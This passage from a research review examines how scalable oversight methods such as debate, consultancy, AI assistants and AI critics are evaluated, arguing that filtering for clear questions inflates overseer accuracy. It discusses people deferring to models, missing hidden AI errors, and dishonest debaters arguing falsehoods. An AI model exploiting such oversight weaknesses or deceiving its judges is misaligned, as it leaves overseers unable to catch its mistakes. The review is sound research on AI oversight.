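Carro and colleagues also gave the debates to language-model judges, with mixed results. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that change could be due to chance. The small open model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. The researchers suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks. Many of these facts were probably in the larger models' training data, so a debate added little information and could lead them to abandon correct answers.

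Elasky and colleagues looked for a rule to predict when debate helps. In their tests on programming problems and logic puzzles, adding a critic helped the judge in three of the five combinations of models and made no difference in the other two. The gains ranged from 7 to 16 points on a measure that gives equal weight to recognizing right and wrong solutions.

Two conditions held in all three successful combinations and failed in the other two. The critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's objections instead of merely summarizing them. Among the correct verdicts the researchers reviewed from one of the failures, the judge did its own checking in 67% to 82% without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one. Five combinations are too few to make these conditions more than a hypothesis, and weaker models might also fail for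 other reasons.

The second condition helps explain why obfuscated arguments are so difficult. An honest debater who faces one still knows better than the judge which answer is right, but can't point to a specific mistake for the judge to check. Programming is a favourable case because a critic can give an input on which the program fails, and the judge can work through it. Elasky and colleagues chose tasks like this so that they could measure the judge's accuracy. They hope that debate might expose a hidden assumption in a research proposal in the same way, but say that their experiments don't test this.

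### How much of the gap comes from the questions?

Accuracy after debate was between 14 and 30 points lower in the two newer experiments with human judges than in the two successful ones on short stories, but the experiments differ in much more than their questions.

| | Michael and colleagues | Khan and colleagues | Rahman and colleagues | Carro and colleagues (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | Short stories | Short stories | COVID-19 claims | Technology |
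| Accuracy before debate | About 50% | About 60% (separate questions) | 63.2% | 41.3% |
| Accuracy after debate | 84% | 88% | 70.1% | 57.6% |
| Judges' prior beliefs | Almost none | Almost none | Often strong | Half right, half wrong |
| Evidence | Verified quotations | Verified quotations | Cited sources | Debaters' own statements |
| Debaters | People, mostly from a debate team | GPT-4-Turbo, best of 16 arguments | GPT-4o | Claude Opus 4.5 |
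| Judges' experience | Many debates, with feedback | The better 21 of 30 judges | About nine debates each | One debate each |

Differences in starting accuracy explain little of the gap. The judges of COVID-19 claims started out more accurate than the story judges but ended up much less accurate. Debate removed about two-thirds of the mistakes that story judges would have made without it, but only 19% of the mistakes on COVID-19 claims and 28% of those on technology.

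Prior beliefs probably explain more. Rahman and colleagues asked judges how confident they were before each debate. Judges who started wrong but unsure switched to the right answer 62% of the time, compared with only 33% for those who were wrong and very confident. Judges who began with low confidence, whether right or wrong, finished with an accuracy of 76.7%. These judges are the most similar to the story judges, who had no reason to favour either answer, and their score is about halfway between the COVID-19 average and the 84% for human debates about stories. But judging by the percentages, there were only about 30 such sessions, so the margin of error is 15 points either way.

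Verified quotations may matter even more. The technology experiment had none, so when one debater said something had happened and the other said it hadn't, the judge had no way to check. Kenton and colleagues warn that a tool for verifying quotations may be an unrealistic aid when people supervise systems far more capable than themselves. If so, the results of the story experiments may be too optimistic for a reason unrelated to which questions the researchers discarded.

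The debaters' ability is unlikely to explain the lower scores on technology, since Claude Opus 4.5 is much more capable than GPT-4-Turbo, although some of that extra skill helps the dishonest side. Differences between judges are a more likely explanation. In the human debates run by Michael and colleagues, the two best judges were right in all 36 debates they judged between them, and everyone in the top half was right at least 90% of the time. The average was 84%, so the weaker judges must have scored well below that on the same kind of question. Someone judging a debate for the first time might do even worse.

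We can't confidently attribute any of the 14 to 30 points to clarity filtering, and its contribution could be zero. All four experiments used questions with verifiable answers, so none measured what happens without that filtering. The broader choice of questions may still matter, because a few lines of text can often settle a question about a story. The physics debates suggest that judges struggle without such evidence, but those debates produced no accuracy figures to compare.

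Judges' accuracy after debate ranged from 58% to 88% across four experiments whose questions all had answers that the researchers considered settled. The 84% and 88% from short stories are therefore poor predictions even for other questions with clear answers, let alone for the ones that the filters removed.

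## What do experiments with AI assistants and critics show?

People with an AI assistant or critic often do better than people without one. In several experiments, however, the help improved their answers mainly where the model was right, and they seldom caught its mistakes. Such results can make overseers look more capable than they are, even when researchers haven't removed any questions. Over-cleaning is a separate problem that also affects studies of error-finding in long answers, because researchers tend to keep the errors that experts agree on and can point to.

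### The first sandwiching experiment

Bowman and colleagues were the first to test Cotra's proposal. Their participants answered 100 questions while chatting with an AI assistant, then a different 100 questions alone. On QuALITY, participants had five minutes per question, which was not enough to read a 5,000-word story, but the assistant had the whole text.

| Who answered | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
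| People alone | 57% | 49% |
| Assistant alone | 57% | 59% |
| Assistant alone, using the best of 20 attempts at step-by-step reasoning | 66% | 67% |
| People with the assistant | 75% | 77% |

The team drew its questions at random and didn't filter them further for clarity, so its warning about unambiguous questions refers to the datasets it chose. QuALITY's mild filter left in some questions of interpretation, such as what a story's message was, and participants found the assistant less useful on these. The assistant seemed to invent details or rely on weak evidence more often when questions were more open. A stricter filter would probably have removed some of these questions and raised participants' scores with the assistant, but the team did not report accuracy on them separately.

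Bowman and colleagues left one of the five participants in each task out of their results, because a sandwiching experiment needs overseers who know less than the model. Working alone, these two participants did far better than the other four in their groups (84% against 57% on MMLU, and 89% against 49% on QuALITY). Including them would have raised the unaided averages to about 63% and 57%. As the researchers acknowledge, leaving them out lowered the baseline and so made the assistant look more helpful.

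### Did the participants oversee the assistant or defer to it?

Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the conversations from this experiment. On MMLU, participants sent an average of 4.5 messages before a correct answer and 5.6 before a wrong one, and they were most accurate when they sent none. A replication with a stronger model showed the same pattern. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people answered the questions they knew and deferred to the assistant on the rest.

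A rough calculation shows how much this strategy could raise scores. Suppose people either know the answer to an MMLU question or guess among its four options. To score 57% alone, they must know 43% of the answers. If they accept the assistant's answer to every other question, and it is right on 57% of those, they will score about 76%, close to the observed 75%. A person and an assistant can therefore outscore either one alone without anyone checking an argument. The close match may be a coincidence, because the assistant was probably less accurate on questions that people found hard.

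The message counts are limited evidence that talking to the assistant led to wrong answers, because people talk longer about harder questions. Long conversations would therefore go with wrong answers even if talking helped. On QuALITY, Recchia and colleagues found no such pattern, and participants had little chance of already knowing the answers. Many asked the assistant for a quotation and then searched the story for it, which let them check what it said, though this works best on questions that a short passage can settle.

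As models improve, deferring becomes a less useful form of oversight. If a model's mistakes are spread evenly over the questions, someone who knows 43% of the answers can correct at most 43% of the mistakes. This person can't correct any mistakes on questions that only the model can answer.

### Two experiments that ruled out prior knowledge

Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments with questions that participants probably couldn't answer alone. Each question had two answer options and covered law, surgery or Lojban (a constructed language).

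In the first, 192 people answered four questions each while chatting with a language model. Half of them also read the model's arguments for both options beforehand. The model alone was right 75% of the time. People who only chatted with it were right 69% of the time, significantly less often than the model. Those who also read the arguments were right 73% of the time, not significantly different from the model. In the longer version of the paper, Recchia and colleagues report that the arguments improved accuracy on questions where the model was wrong.

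In the second experiment, 106 freelancers worked through 48 questions over several weeks. For each question, they read GPT-4's answer, knowing that its answers were "correct most of the time, but not all of the time", and then spent about 20 minutes researching it online. Half of them also received a list of points to investigate, which GPT-4 had written for that answer. Freelancers with the list were right 73% of the time, compared with 74% for those without it. They would have scored 75% by accepting every GPT-4 answer. Scores within each group varied so little that the list is unlikely to have helped by more than about one percentage point on these questions.

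Research also made participants more confident in GPT-4's answers, including the wrong ones. Several said they took the answer to be right because they had found nothing to contradict it. When specialists reviewed the lists for the 12 questions GPT-4 got wrong, they thought only 39% of the points were likely to lead a non-expert towards the correct answer.

Specialists had verified the answers to these questions, yet people with 20 minutes and an internet connection still did no better than the model. As in the physics and technology debates, clear answers did not make the questions easy to oversee. Recchia and colleagues tested only simple methods, and they caution that their results provide little evidence about stronger ones, such as debate over several rounds.

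### How deference and over-cleaning could combine

When people defer to the model, an oversight method can look better than it is even if the questions are unchanged, because people already know some answers and the model is right about many others. Over-cleaning can then raise the score further, since models, like people, tend to be more accurate on questions that experts agree about.

Suppose half of the candidate questions are clear and half are contestable. Overseers know the answers to 40% of the clear questions and 20% of the contestable ones. The model answers 80% of the clear questions and 60% of the contestable ones correctly, whether or not the overseers know the answer. If the overseers defer to the model whenever they don't know, they will score 88% on the clear questions and 68% on the contestable ones, or 78% overall. If a clarity filter then raises the share of clear questions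 to 71%, as the three-expert rule did in the earlier example, their score rises to 82%. The model alone would score 74% on the same test. The overseers do better only because they correct the model on questions whose answers they already knew, but the result looks like successful oversight.

A difficulty filter helps against deference because it removes questions that people can answer alone, but the clarity filter does not help reveal it. Researchers can look for deference directly by comparing overseers' accuracy with the model's, as Recchia and colleagues recommend, and by checking how often overseers are right on the questions the model gets wrong.

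### Inserted bugs and natural ones

In practice, an overseer often has to review a long piece of work, such as a computer program, and say what is wrong with it. To test how well this is done, experimenters need to know where the errors are. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI trained a model called CriticGPT to point out bugs in code written by ChatGPT. They paid programmers to insert subtle bugs, check that an AI critic sometimes missed each one, and describe it.

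They also tested the critic on natural bugs, which ChatGPT had produced by itself. These came from answers that an earlier reviewer had rated poorly, clearly describing the problem. This selected for clear errors, because it excluded bugs that no reviewer had noticed or that the reviewer had failed to explain well.

| | Inserted bugs | Natural bugs |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Programmers edited ChatGPT's code | ChatGPT's own mistakes |
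| Condition for inclusion | A critic sometimes missed the bug | A reviewer had already found it and described it clearly |
| Difficulty for human reviewers | Harder | Easier |
| Average severity | Higher | Lower |
| How often raters preferred CriticGPT's review to a person's | More than 80% | 63% |

CriticGPT's advantage was smaller on the natural bugs, but this comparison can't isolate the effect of clarity. People needed less help with the natural bugs, since someone had already caught each one. The critic was also trained mostly on data with inserted bugs, and McAleese and colleagues found that it learned not to report kinds of error that were rare among the inserted bugs.

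The raters' agreement shows why the team wanted known bugs. When raters compared two reviews of ordinary low-rated code, with no description of a bug, they often disagreed about which was better. They agreed much more about reviews of code with inserted bugs, where they had a description from the person who planted the bug. They also agreed more on whether a review mentioned that bug than on whether it was thorough or raised trivial complaints. Some of the increase in agreement must come from having a description, whatever the kind of bug.

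Some natural errors are missing from the set. McAleese and colleagues ran the critic on ChatGPT answers, mostly not code, that a first reviewer had called "flawless". When the critic reported a problem, a second person reviewed the answer using the critique, and in 24% of cases judged that the problem substantially lowered the rating. In a separate check without critiques, second reviewers gave similarly poor ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers. The critic seems to have found errors that people had missed, but seeing a confident criticism may also have made the reviewers harsher, and there was no answer key to check their judgments against.

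A smaller experiment used competition programming problems, where automatic tests establish which program works. Programmers saw a working program and a failing one, and had 20 minutes to pick the working one without running either. The critic did not help them significantly, although the right answer was beyond dispute.

### What experts dropped from FindTheFlaws

In *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) built five datasets for oversight research, each containing long answers with known errors. They describe the vetting in enough detail to show how much disagreement they had to set aside.

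| Material | How the team checked it | What it set aside |
|---|---|---|
| Medical exam questions | Two clinicians answered each question and reviewed GPT-4's answer | 97 of 319 questions, where neither clinician chose the answer in the key |
| GPQA Diamond | Specialists reviewed a correct solution and a flawed one, rewriting them where necessary | 7 of 198 questions, where the specialists disputed the answer |
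| University mathematics and science | The researchers reviewed errors that GPT-4 had inserted | 92 of 187 questions, for mistakes, missing detail or unsuitable errors |
| Programming | Two programmers judged each program and two explanations of it | 323 explanations that reached the right verdict but had other problems |
| Law, surgery and Lojban | Two or three specialists reviewed every sentence | 890 of 4,843 sentences, where only one reviewer objected |

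The clinicians spent a median of 29 minutes on each medical question, and on 30% of them neither clinician matched the answer key. The researchers say they can't tell whether a given question was too hard, its key was wrong, or British and American practice differed. They marked these questions as unreliable but kept them in the published data, so others can still study them.

The sentence reviews show most directly how filtering for clarity can favour obvious errors. Specialists objected to 2,786 sentences, but in 32% of those cases no other reviewer agreed, and the team left the sentence out of its evaluation. In surgery, the figure was 44%. Some of these lone objections were probably mistaken, but others may have been correct, which would mean that a qualified reviewer had overlooked the error.

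Like the unanimity rule for questions, requiring two reviewers to notice an error removes subtle errors more often than obvious ones. A sentence with a subtle error can also end up counted as correct when both reviewers miss it. If each reviewer independently notices such an error 60% of the time, this will happen 16% of the time.

### Are precisely marked errors easier to notice?

When experts can trace an error to one line, a reader can often check that line on its own. For example, a medical report might give a dose in grams instead of milligrams, and anyone who looks up the dose will see the mistake. Another report might compare patients who chose a treatment with patients who refused it. Each sentence could be accurate, but the conclusion would be unreliable because the two groups differed from the start. Experts might agree that this report is flawed but mark different sentences, or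 none, because the flaw is an omission.

The vetting rules favour errors that are easy to locate and explain. For GPQA, the team asked specialists to write flawed solutions with a "clear, unambiguous 'first error'", so that other specialists would agree on where it was. McAleese and colleagues say they did not investigate bugs that spread over many lines or are hard to explain.

However, a precise error can still be hard to notice. The specialists who wrote the GPQA errors were trying to fool non-experts who had time to search the internet. The inserted bugs had precise descriptions too, and reviewers found them harder than the natural ones. People who plant errors can deliberately make them hard to see, which may offset any advantage of errors that are easy to mark.

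In the published version of *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) asked language models to find the flaw in explanations of whether a program worked. When an explanation reached the wrong verdict, the best model named the same error as an expert 77% of the time, and other human experts did so 60% of the time. When it reached the right verdict by faulty reasoning, the figures fell to 40% and 26%. The second kind of flaw may be harder to find, but the human experts also disagreed more about what the flaw was, and anyone who named a different, equally real problem was marked wrong.

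Neither study tests whether precisely marked errors are easier for overseers to notice. *FindTheFlaws* measures models, with experts as a reference, and has no non-expert human overseers. McAleese and colleagues' reviewers were programmers with a median of five years' experience, though they sometimes did not know a particular library. Both sets of bugs in that study contained only errors that someone had already described clearly, so there were no vague or disputed errors for comparison.

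### Mistakes that models make on their own

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, October 2026) studies models' ordinary mistakes rather than planted answers. In it, 416 people judged 3,957 items, including factual questions, signs of deception in conversations and unsafe plans for a robot. Some people worked alone. Others saw three candidate answers from a model, or worked through the problem in smaller steps that a model had partly filled in. Three people judged each item under each condition, and the study used their most common answer.

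| | Candidate answers | Smaller steps |
|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy, without help and with it | 62.5% → 61.7% | 62.5% → 64.5% |
| Accuracy where the model was wrong | 36.7% → 20.6% | 36.2% → 21.8% |
| Change where the model was right | +7.3 points | +11.5 points |

Overall accuracy barely changed, but people corrected far fewer of the model's mistakes. Their accuracy in recognising unsafe robot plans also fell, from 89.7% to 81.2% with candidate answers and to 84.9% with smaller steps. This fits the explanation that people tend to defer. The study doesn't establish that the assistance caused the fall, because Shi and colleagues recruited people for each condition separately and have no record of assigning them at random.

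These mistakes are natural, but the researchers still filtered the items, accepting only datasets whose labels were at least 90% accurate and on which a model scored below 70%. The label requirement is easy to defend here, since wrong labels are overrepresented among a model's apparent mistakes. The main model matched the labels on 65% of the items. If one label in ten were wrong, and the model had given the true answer to 70% of the mislabeled items, a fifth of its apparent mistakes would be correct answers. People who agreed with those answers would be marked as having missed an error.

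Whether assistance helps also depends on the task and the form the assistance takes. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) found that dividing a problem into steps raised people's accuracy by 25 points on QuALITY but did not raise it on three tests of detecting deception. The paper suggests that the steps drew attention to what a conversation was about and away from whether the AI was being deceptive. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) found that people checking facts relied too much on an AI when it showed its verdict and explanation, but trusted it more appropriately when it showed only search results and evidence. This agrees with the debate experiments, in which quotations helped judges more than arguments did.

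People who supervise AI agents encounter errors that have no obvious signs. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with an agent whose work was sometimes correct, sometimes visibly broken and sometimes defective with no visible sign. They were often highly confident even when they missed the hidden defects. Many ran only generic checks, and some saw evidence of a defect but misread it.

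Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, found that people reading a log of an agent's steps missed small errors with large consequences. A new display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped them find errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy. The study also found that users' standards for a correct result were subjective and could change, which makes it hard to score this oversight against one fixed answer.

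## Does over-cleaning matter if the aim is only to compare methods?

Someone could accept that filtering inflates accuracy and still defend it, because most oversight experiments compare one method with another. The defence runs as follows:

1. Researchers want to know which method is better, not how accurate judges will be in practice.
2. Both methods face the same kept questions.
3. The filter therefore raises both scores equally, and the difference between them is correct.

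Researchers often need only a ranking, for example when they decide whether to develop debate or consultancy further. But they may also need to know whether the better method is good enough to use and, if it costs twice as much, how much better it is.

Both methods also face broadly the same questions. Khan and colleagues tested both on the same 47 questions. Michael and colleagues had less control, since they added consultancy about four months after the debates began, but all their questions had to pass the same filter.

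The mistake is in the conclusion. As before, let *r* be the share of questions kept, and *K* and *D* a method's accuracy on the kept and discarded questions. The filter then overstates method A's lead over method B by

(1 − *r*)[(*K*<sub>A</sub> − *K*<sub>B</sub>) − (*D*<sub>A</sub> − *D*<sub>B</sub>)].

Discarding questions leaves method A's measured lead over method B unchanged only if A leads by the same amount on the discarded questions as on the kept ones. Using the same questions for both methods doesn't guarantee that.

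### How the ranking can reverse

In the experiment by Khan and colleagues, debate scored 88% and consultancy 78% on clear questions. Suppose that on contestable questions debate scored 55% and consultancy 62%. These last two figures are invented, but such a reversal is possible. Two skilled debaters who can both cite real specialists might leave a judge guessing, while a judge who spends the whole session questioning one consultant might find the gaps in a weak case.

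| Contestable share of the questions | Debate | Consultancy | Debate's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 88.0% | 78.0% | +10.0 |
| 25% | 79.8% | 74.0% | +5.8 |
| 50% | 71.5% | 70.0% | +1.5 |
| 80% | 61.6% | 65.2% | −3.6 |
| 100% | 55.0% | 62.0% | −7.0 |

If *c* is the contestable share, debate's lead in points is 10 − 17*c*, so consultancy is better once *c* exceeds about 59%.

A filter hides the reversal only if it is strict enough. Suppose 80% of the candidate questions are contestable, and experts have the same accuracy as in the earlier example. If three experts must agree on the true answer, 62% of the kept questions are contestable and consultancy stays ahead by half a point. If five must agree, the contestable share falls to 46% and debate appears two points better.

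In a milder case, over-cleaning exaggerates the gap between methods but leaves their ranking correct. If both methods scored 60% on contestable questions, debate would never fall behind, but its ten-point lead on the cleaned set would shrink to two points if 80% of the questions were contestable.

### Does debate's lead change in practice?

The best evidence that over-cleaning doesn't matter for comparing methods is how stable debate's lead over consultancy has been. In the four experiments with human judges that found an advantage for debate, the lead was nine or ten points, although overall accuracy varied widely between experiments. But all four used questions with settled answers, and the lead on technology questions has a margin of error of about 15 points. The choice of baseline also favours debate, because in consultancy half the judges hear only the wrong side.

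A baseline without this handicap gives less stable results. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), two strong models answered hard exam questions, and the researchers kept only the questions that exactly one model got right. A weaker model then judged either a debate between the two or their independent arguments (double consultancy). The table shows the results with GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 as the experts and GPT-4o-mini as the judge.

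| Question set | Questions | Debate | Double consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 126 | 63.9% | 60.9% |
| SuperGPQA (285 graduate subjects) | 153 | 68.3% | 66.7% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (multiple choice) | 88 | 34.7% | 58.0% |

The small leads on the first two sets could be chance, but the deficit on Humanity's Last Exam is large. After a debate, the judge did worse there than if it had picked between the two experts' answers at random. Jiang and colleagues also tried a second judge and a second pair of experts. In all four combinations, debate lost to double consultancy by more than 12 points on Humanity's Last Exam and came within about three points of it on GPQA. The sets differ in difficulty and subject, and all have official answers, so the experiment doesn't isolate contestability, but it does show that a comparison on one set of questions can be a poor guide to another.

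The ranking can also depend on what the judge believes beforehand. Carro and colleagues instructed a Claude Sonnet 4 judge to hold either a true or a false general belief about each topic. The judge's accuracy was 93% after debate and 75% after consultancy when the belief was true, but 8% and 21% when it was false. Debate therefore gives higher average accuracy only if fewer than about 59% of judges start with the false belief. The invented example has the same threshold by coincidence.

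For human judges, the error labels from Khan and colleagues are weak evidence that over-cleaning may affect comparisons. Mistakes on answers that were hard to support with quotations occurred in about 3% of debates and 1% of consultancies, while all other mistakes were less than half as common in debates as in consultancies. But, as explained earlier, it is also easier to notice in debates that an answer is hard to support with quotations.

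### Ceiling effects

Filtering can also hide a real difference. If one method scores 97% on easy questions and another 96%, a test of a few hundred questions can't separate them, even if they would score 80% and 65% on harder ones.

For example, Carro and colleagues tested language models as judges without giving them any instructed beliefs. GPT-5.2's accuracy improved after debate by a statistically significant amount. Gemini 3 Flash's rose from 92.9% to 96.0%, which was not statistically significant, yet debate removed a larger share of Gemini's mistakes (43%) than of GPT-5.2's (37%). Gemini made so few mistakes before debate that the test could not reliably detect the improvement.

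A difficulty filter helps to prevent this, but researchers have to find questions that are both hard and reliably labelled. Elasky and colleagues surveyed the available benchmarks for their debate experiments and found most of them "either saturated or noisily labeled". If the questions with doubtful labels are also the hard ones, removing them can turn a noisy benchmark into a saturated one.

### Starting clean and relaxing later

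Another defence is that over-cleaning is only an early stage of research. Bowman and colleagues thought it most productive to keep their simplifications "in place at first" and remove them as it became clearer which methods were promising. They argued that progress on the simplified problem is still progress on the general one.

This is sensible if clean questions are used to eliminate methods that don't work. A method that can't help a judge find a settled answer is unlikely to help with a disputed one, and testing it on clean questions takes few resources. But using the same questions to choose the best of several working methods requires the methods to rank in the same order on contestable questions. In the invented example, a team that kept only the winner of the first stage would discard consultancy, which is the better method when most of the target questions are contestable.

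Bowman and colleagues considered success with a static model nearly as strong a result as success in a full sandwiching experiment, because people who can reliably get good answers from a model have already solved much of the problem. They made no such claim about their other simplification, replacing experts with labels, which they said limits how precisely researchers can measure whether a solution is satisfactory.

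Later experiments have changed the subject matter more than the type of question. Elasky and colleagues (2026) tested debate only on programs and puzzles with checkable answers. Jiang and colleagues came closer to relaxing this restriction by using questions on which two models had naturally disagreed. They chose natural disagreements because these may better reflect real use, and acknowledged that such disagreements may not have a well-defined true answer. But they still used an answer key to select the cases where exactly one model was right.

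A harder or more realistic topic is therefore not enough to count as having relaxed the restriction. The test would have to:

- include questions that experts dispute or can't readily grade, in roughly the proportion expected among the target questions;
- let the judge conclude that neither answer is established;
- have experts assess that conclusion, instead of matching it to a single label;
- report results on these questions separately, so that readers can see whether the ranking of methods changes.

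The important step is from clean questions to fuzzy tasks that people judge badly. Bowkis and colleagues argue that performance on these tasks can't be evaluated directly, and that debate may not work on them because it has no good way to combine correlated evidence. For example, ten safety tests may all rest on the same doubtful assumption. Each result could hold up in a debate even though the conclusion drawn from all ten is far too confident. A method with this weakness could do well on clean questions, so researchers need to start relaxing the restriction to such questions before they settle on a method.

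### Can judges set unclear questions aside?

Perhaps overseers don't need to answer contestable questions. If they recognize such questions and abstain, their accuracy on clear questions is what matters. Michael and colleagues similarly expect that some debates will be too complex for a judge to resolve, and they want the judge to end up uncertain in those cases instead of confidently wrong.

Khan and colleagues provide the best evidence that this could work. In their experiments, debate beat consultancy at every confidence threshold. When they dropped debate judgements made with less than 75% confidence, 65% of the questions remained, and judges got 94% of those right. The judges were also underconfident. Their accuracy across all questions was 88%, so they must have been right on about 77% of the dropped questions.

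Other experiments show smaller gains or lower accuracy among the confident judgements.

| Judgements | Minimum confidence | Accuracy of all judgements | Accuracy of confident judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues, debate | 75% | 88% | 94% |
| Michael and colleagues, human debate | 95% | 84% | 88% |
| Bowman and colleagues, QuALITY, pooled answers | 99% | 86% | 88% |
| Bowman and colleagues, MMLU, pooled answers | 99% | 78% | 81% |
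| Carro and colleagues, technology debates | 75 out of 100 | 61% | 74% |

In Bowman and colleagues' experiment, pooled answers reached 99% confidence on 89 of 100 QuALITY questions and 84 of 100 MMLU questions. Abstaining on the rest would have removed few questions and left most of the mistakes. Michael and colleagues found overconfidence in the 90% to 100% range under all their conditions. This happened even though their scoring rule rewarded honest probabilities and judges learned the right answer after every debate, feedback that an overseer would not get in practice.

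Some of this apparent overconfidence may come from doubtful answer keys. Michael and colleagues estimated that these limited judges to about 92.5% accuracy, so even an excellent judge who was always 95% confident would look overconfident. But a confident judgement on an arguable question is still a mistake that abstention is meant to prevent.

The larger problem is that Khan and colleagues used a strict clarity filter, so their judges saw only questions that careful readers had found clear. The experiment tests whether judges notice that a debate has failed to settle a clear question, but not whether they recognize a question that has no settled answer, because the filter removed any that readers had identified.

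Suppose a test has 100 clear questions and 100 contestable ones. Judges are confident on 65 of the clear questions and get 94% of those right. When they are confident on a contestable question, they are right 55% of the time. If they are confident on 20 contestable questions, 85% of their confident judgements are right overall. If they are confident on 65, that falls to 75%. With only the clear questions in the test, the figure would be 94% in both cases.

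If most of the target questions are contestable, a judge who correctly abstained on all the contestable ones would make few mistakes but would leave most of the model's work unsupervised.

### Scoring truth-telling instead of accuracy

Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, argue that judge accuracy is the wrong basis for comparing methods. Consider a method in which the judge believes whatever the model says. Since current models usually choose the right answer, this judge would be very accurate, although no oversight has taken place. Their alternative measures how much better a model does by arguing for the truth than by arguing for a falsehood:

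agent score difference = log *p*<sub>true</sub> − log *p*<sub>false</sub>.

Here *p*<sub>true</sub> is the probability the judge gives the true answer after the model argues for it, and *p*<sub>false</sub> is the probability the judge gives the false answer after the model argues for that one instead. The two probabilities come from separate runs, so they needn't add up to 1. If they are 0.8 and 0.6, the score is about 0.29. A judge who believes everything gives 1 in both runs, so the method scores zero.

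In a simultaneous debate between identical models, the judge reads the same transcript whichever side the model argues, so the new score is equivalent to a measure of the judge's accuracy. In consultancy the two measures differ, and the new score can be calculated without assuming how often a consultant would lie.

Sudhir and colleagues tried the score on 100 school mathematics problems, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. They used a version without logarithms, which simplifies to twice the difference between the two probabilities. Debate scored about 1.4, a judge with no help 1.2, and consultancy about 0.3, so on these problems consultancy gave a model less reason to tell the truth than giving the judge no help did.

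The score corrects a real flaw in comparisons between methods, but it still needs an answer key. Without one, researchers could record both probabilities but wouldn't know which to subtract from which. Because the score is an average over questions, a filter can also change it more for one method than another, just as it can with accuracy. Sudhir and colleagues warn that methods may do well in such experiments only because the true answers are available.

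They suggest rating answers for quality instead of marking them true or false. This would allow for partly defensible answers, though someone would still have to supply the ratings. They also suggest reporting a method's worst scores as well as its average, since a single missed failure by a very capable model could be catastrophic. A clarity filter could distort the worst scores even more than the average, because it may remove the questions on which a lie is most convincing.

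## How can difficult questions be kept and still scored?

Researchers have several ways to keep difficult questions in a test. The easiest is to publish how many questions each filter removed. Others require new expert judgements, changes to the debate or years of waiting.

### Counts and worst-case bounds

Once a team publishes its retention rate, readers can work out how far the reported score could be from accuracy on all the candidate questions. Suppose the filters kept 60% of the candidates, and judges got 88% of those right. Their accuracy on all the candidates would then be between 53% (0.60 × 88% ≈ 53%), if they would have got every discarded question wrong, and 93% (53% + 40%), if they would have got every one right.

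The range of possible accuracy is always as wide as the share of questions discarded. *AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data* (2026) shows that no narrower range is justified without further information or assumptions. Collecting more questions doesn't narrow the range, because some outcomes in the larger sample will be missing too, as *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) points out. A team that reports 88% as its judges' general accuracy in effect assumes that the discarded questions resemble the ones it kept.

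*Model Evaluation in the Dark* (2025) works out the same best and worst cases for classifiers with unlabelled test items, and calls the bounds too loose to be useful in practice. The bounds are even looser for comparisons. If debate leads consultancy by ten points on the 60% of questions that were kept, its lead on all the candidate questions could be anywhere from −34 to +46 points. To rule out a reversal of a ten-point lead, the filters would have to keep more than 91% of the candidates, and even QuALITY's mild filter kept only 88%.

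The range is narrower if judges do at least as well as guessing on the discarded two-option questions, and no better than on the kept ones. Their overall accuracy then lies between 73% and 88%. But judges sometimes do worse than guessing, as GPT-4o-mini did after debates on questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very hard problems in many fields.

That benchmark also provides a good example of how to report filtering. In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) re-examined all 2,500 of its questions. They passed 668 unchanged, repaired 1,143 and could not settle the status of 689. They released those 689 too, noting for each the source of the uncertainty and the kind of specialist who might resolve it. Anyone who scores a model on the other 1,811 questions can therefore state bounds on its score for the full set by counting the 689 as all wrong or all right. The bounds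 will be about 28 percentage points apart.

Counts for each subject are also useful, because a single total would not show which subjects lost the most questions. Among the questions that did not pass as they stood, reviewers accepted more than 92% of the problem statements in mathematics and in biology and medicine. In engineering and in the humanities and social sciences, they accepted only 22% to 27% and called most of the others uncertain, not wrong. Dropping the uncertain questions would remove much of those subjects.

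### Accuracy by level of expert agreement

A team can also run debates on the questions that divide experts, and report accuracy separately for unanimous, four-to-one and three-to-two votes. The experts have already voted during vetting, so this mainly takes extra time from the judges. Where there are no expert votes, the team could group questions by the debaters' own ratings of ambiguity, or by how much language models disagree about the answer. In the more reliable of the studies that Nakamura and colleagues replicated, two randomly drawn model labels had about an 8% chance of differing on texts that the human coders agreed about, and a 25% chance on texts that divided them.

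The difficulty is that the answer key gets worse as agreement falls. Suppose each of five experts independently gives the true answer to a two-option question 70% of the time, and the majority vote becomes the key. A judge who is right 65% of the time, whatever the vote, would get these scores:

| Expert vote | Chance that the majority is right | Judge's measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 99% | 65% |
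| 4–1 | 93% | 63% |
| 3–2 | 70% | 56% |

The judge appears nine points worse on the most divisive questions, but the whole decline comes from errors in the answer key. A 30% error rate is realistic for three-to-two votes, since Nie and colleagues overturned 25% and 32% of such majorities. A team that reports accuracy by level of agreement should therefore also report a new expert's accuracy on each group of questions.

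*TRAE* (2026) reports separate results for uncertain items. Its system uses several language models to label texts about companies' environmental, social and governance records. When the models are too uncertain about a text, they debate it and another model decides. On these texts, the decision after debate matched experts' labels more often than a majority vote did, at every uncertainty threshold tested. This is encouraging for debate on difficult items, but experts may not have been uncertain about the same texts, and no person judged the debates.

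### A second look at a random sample

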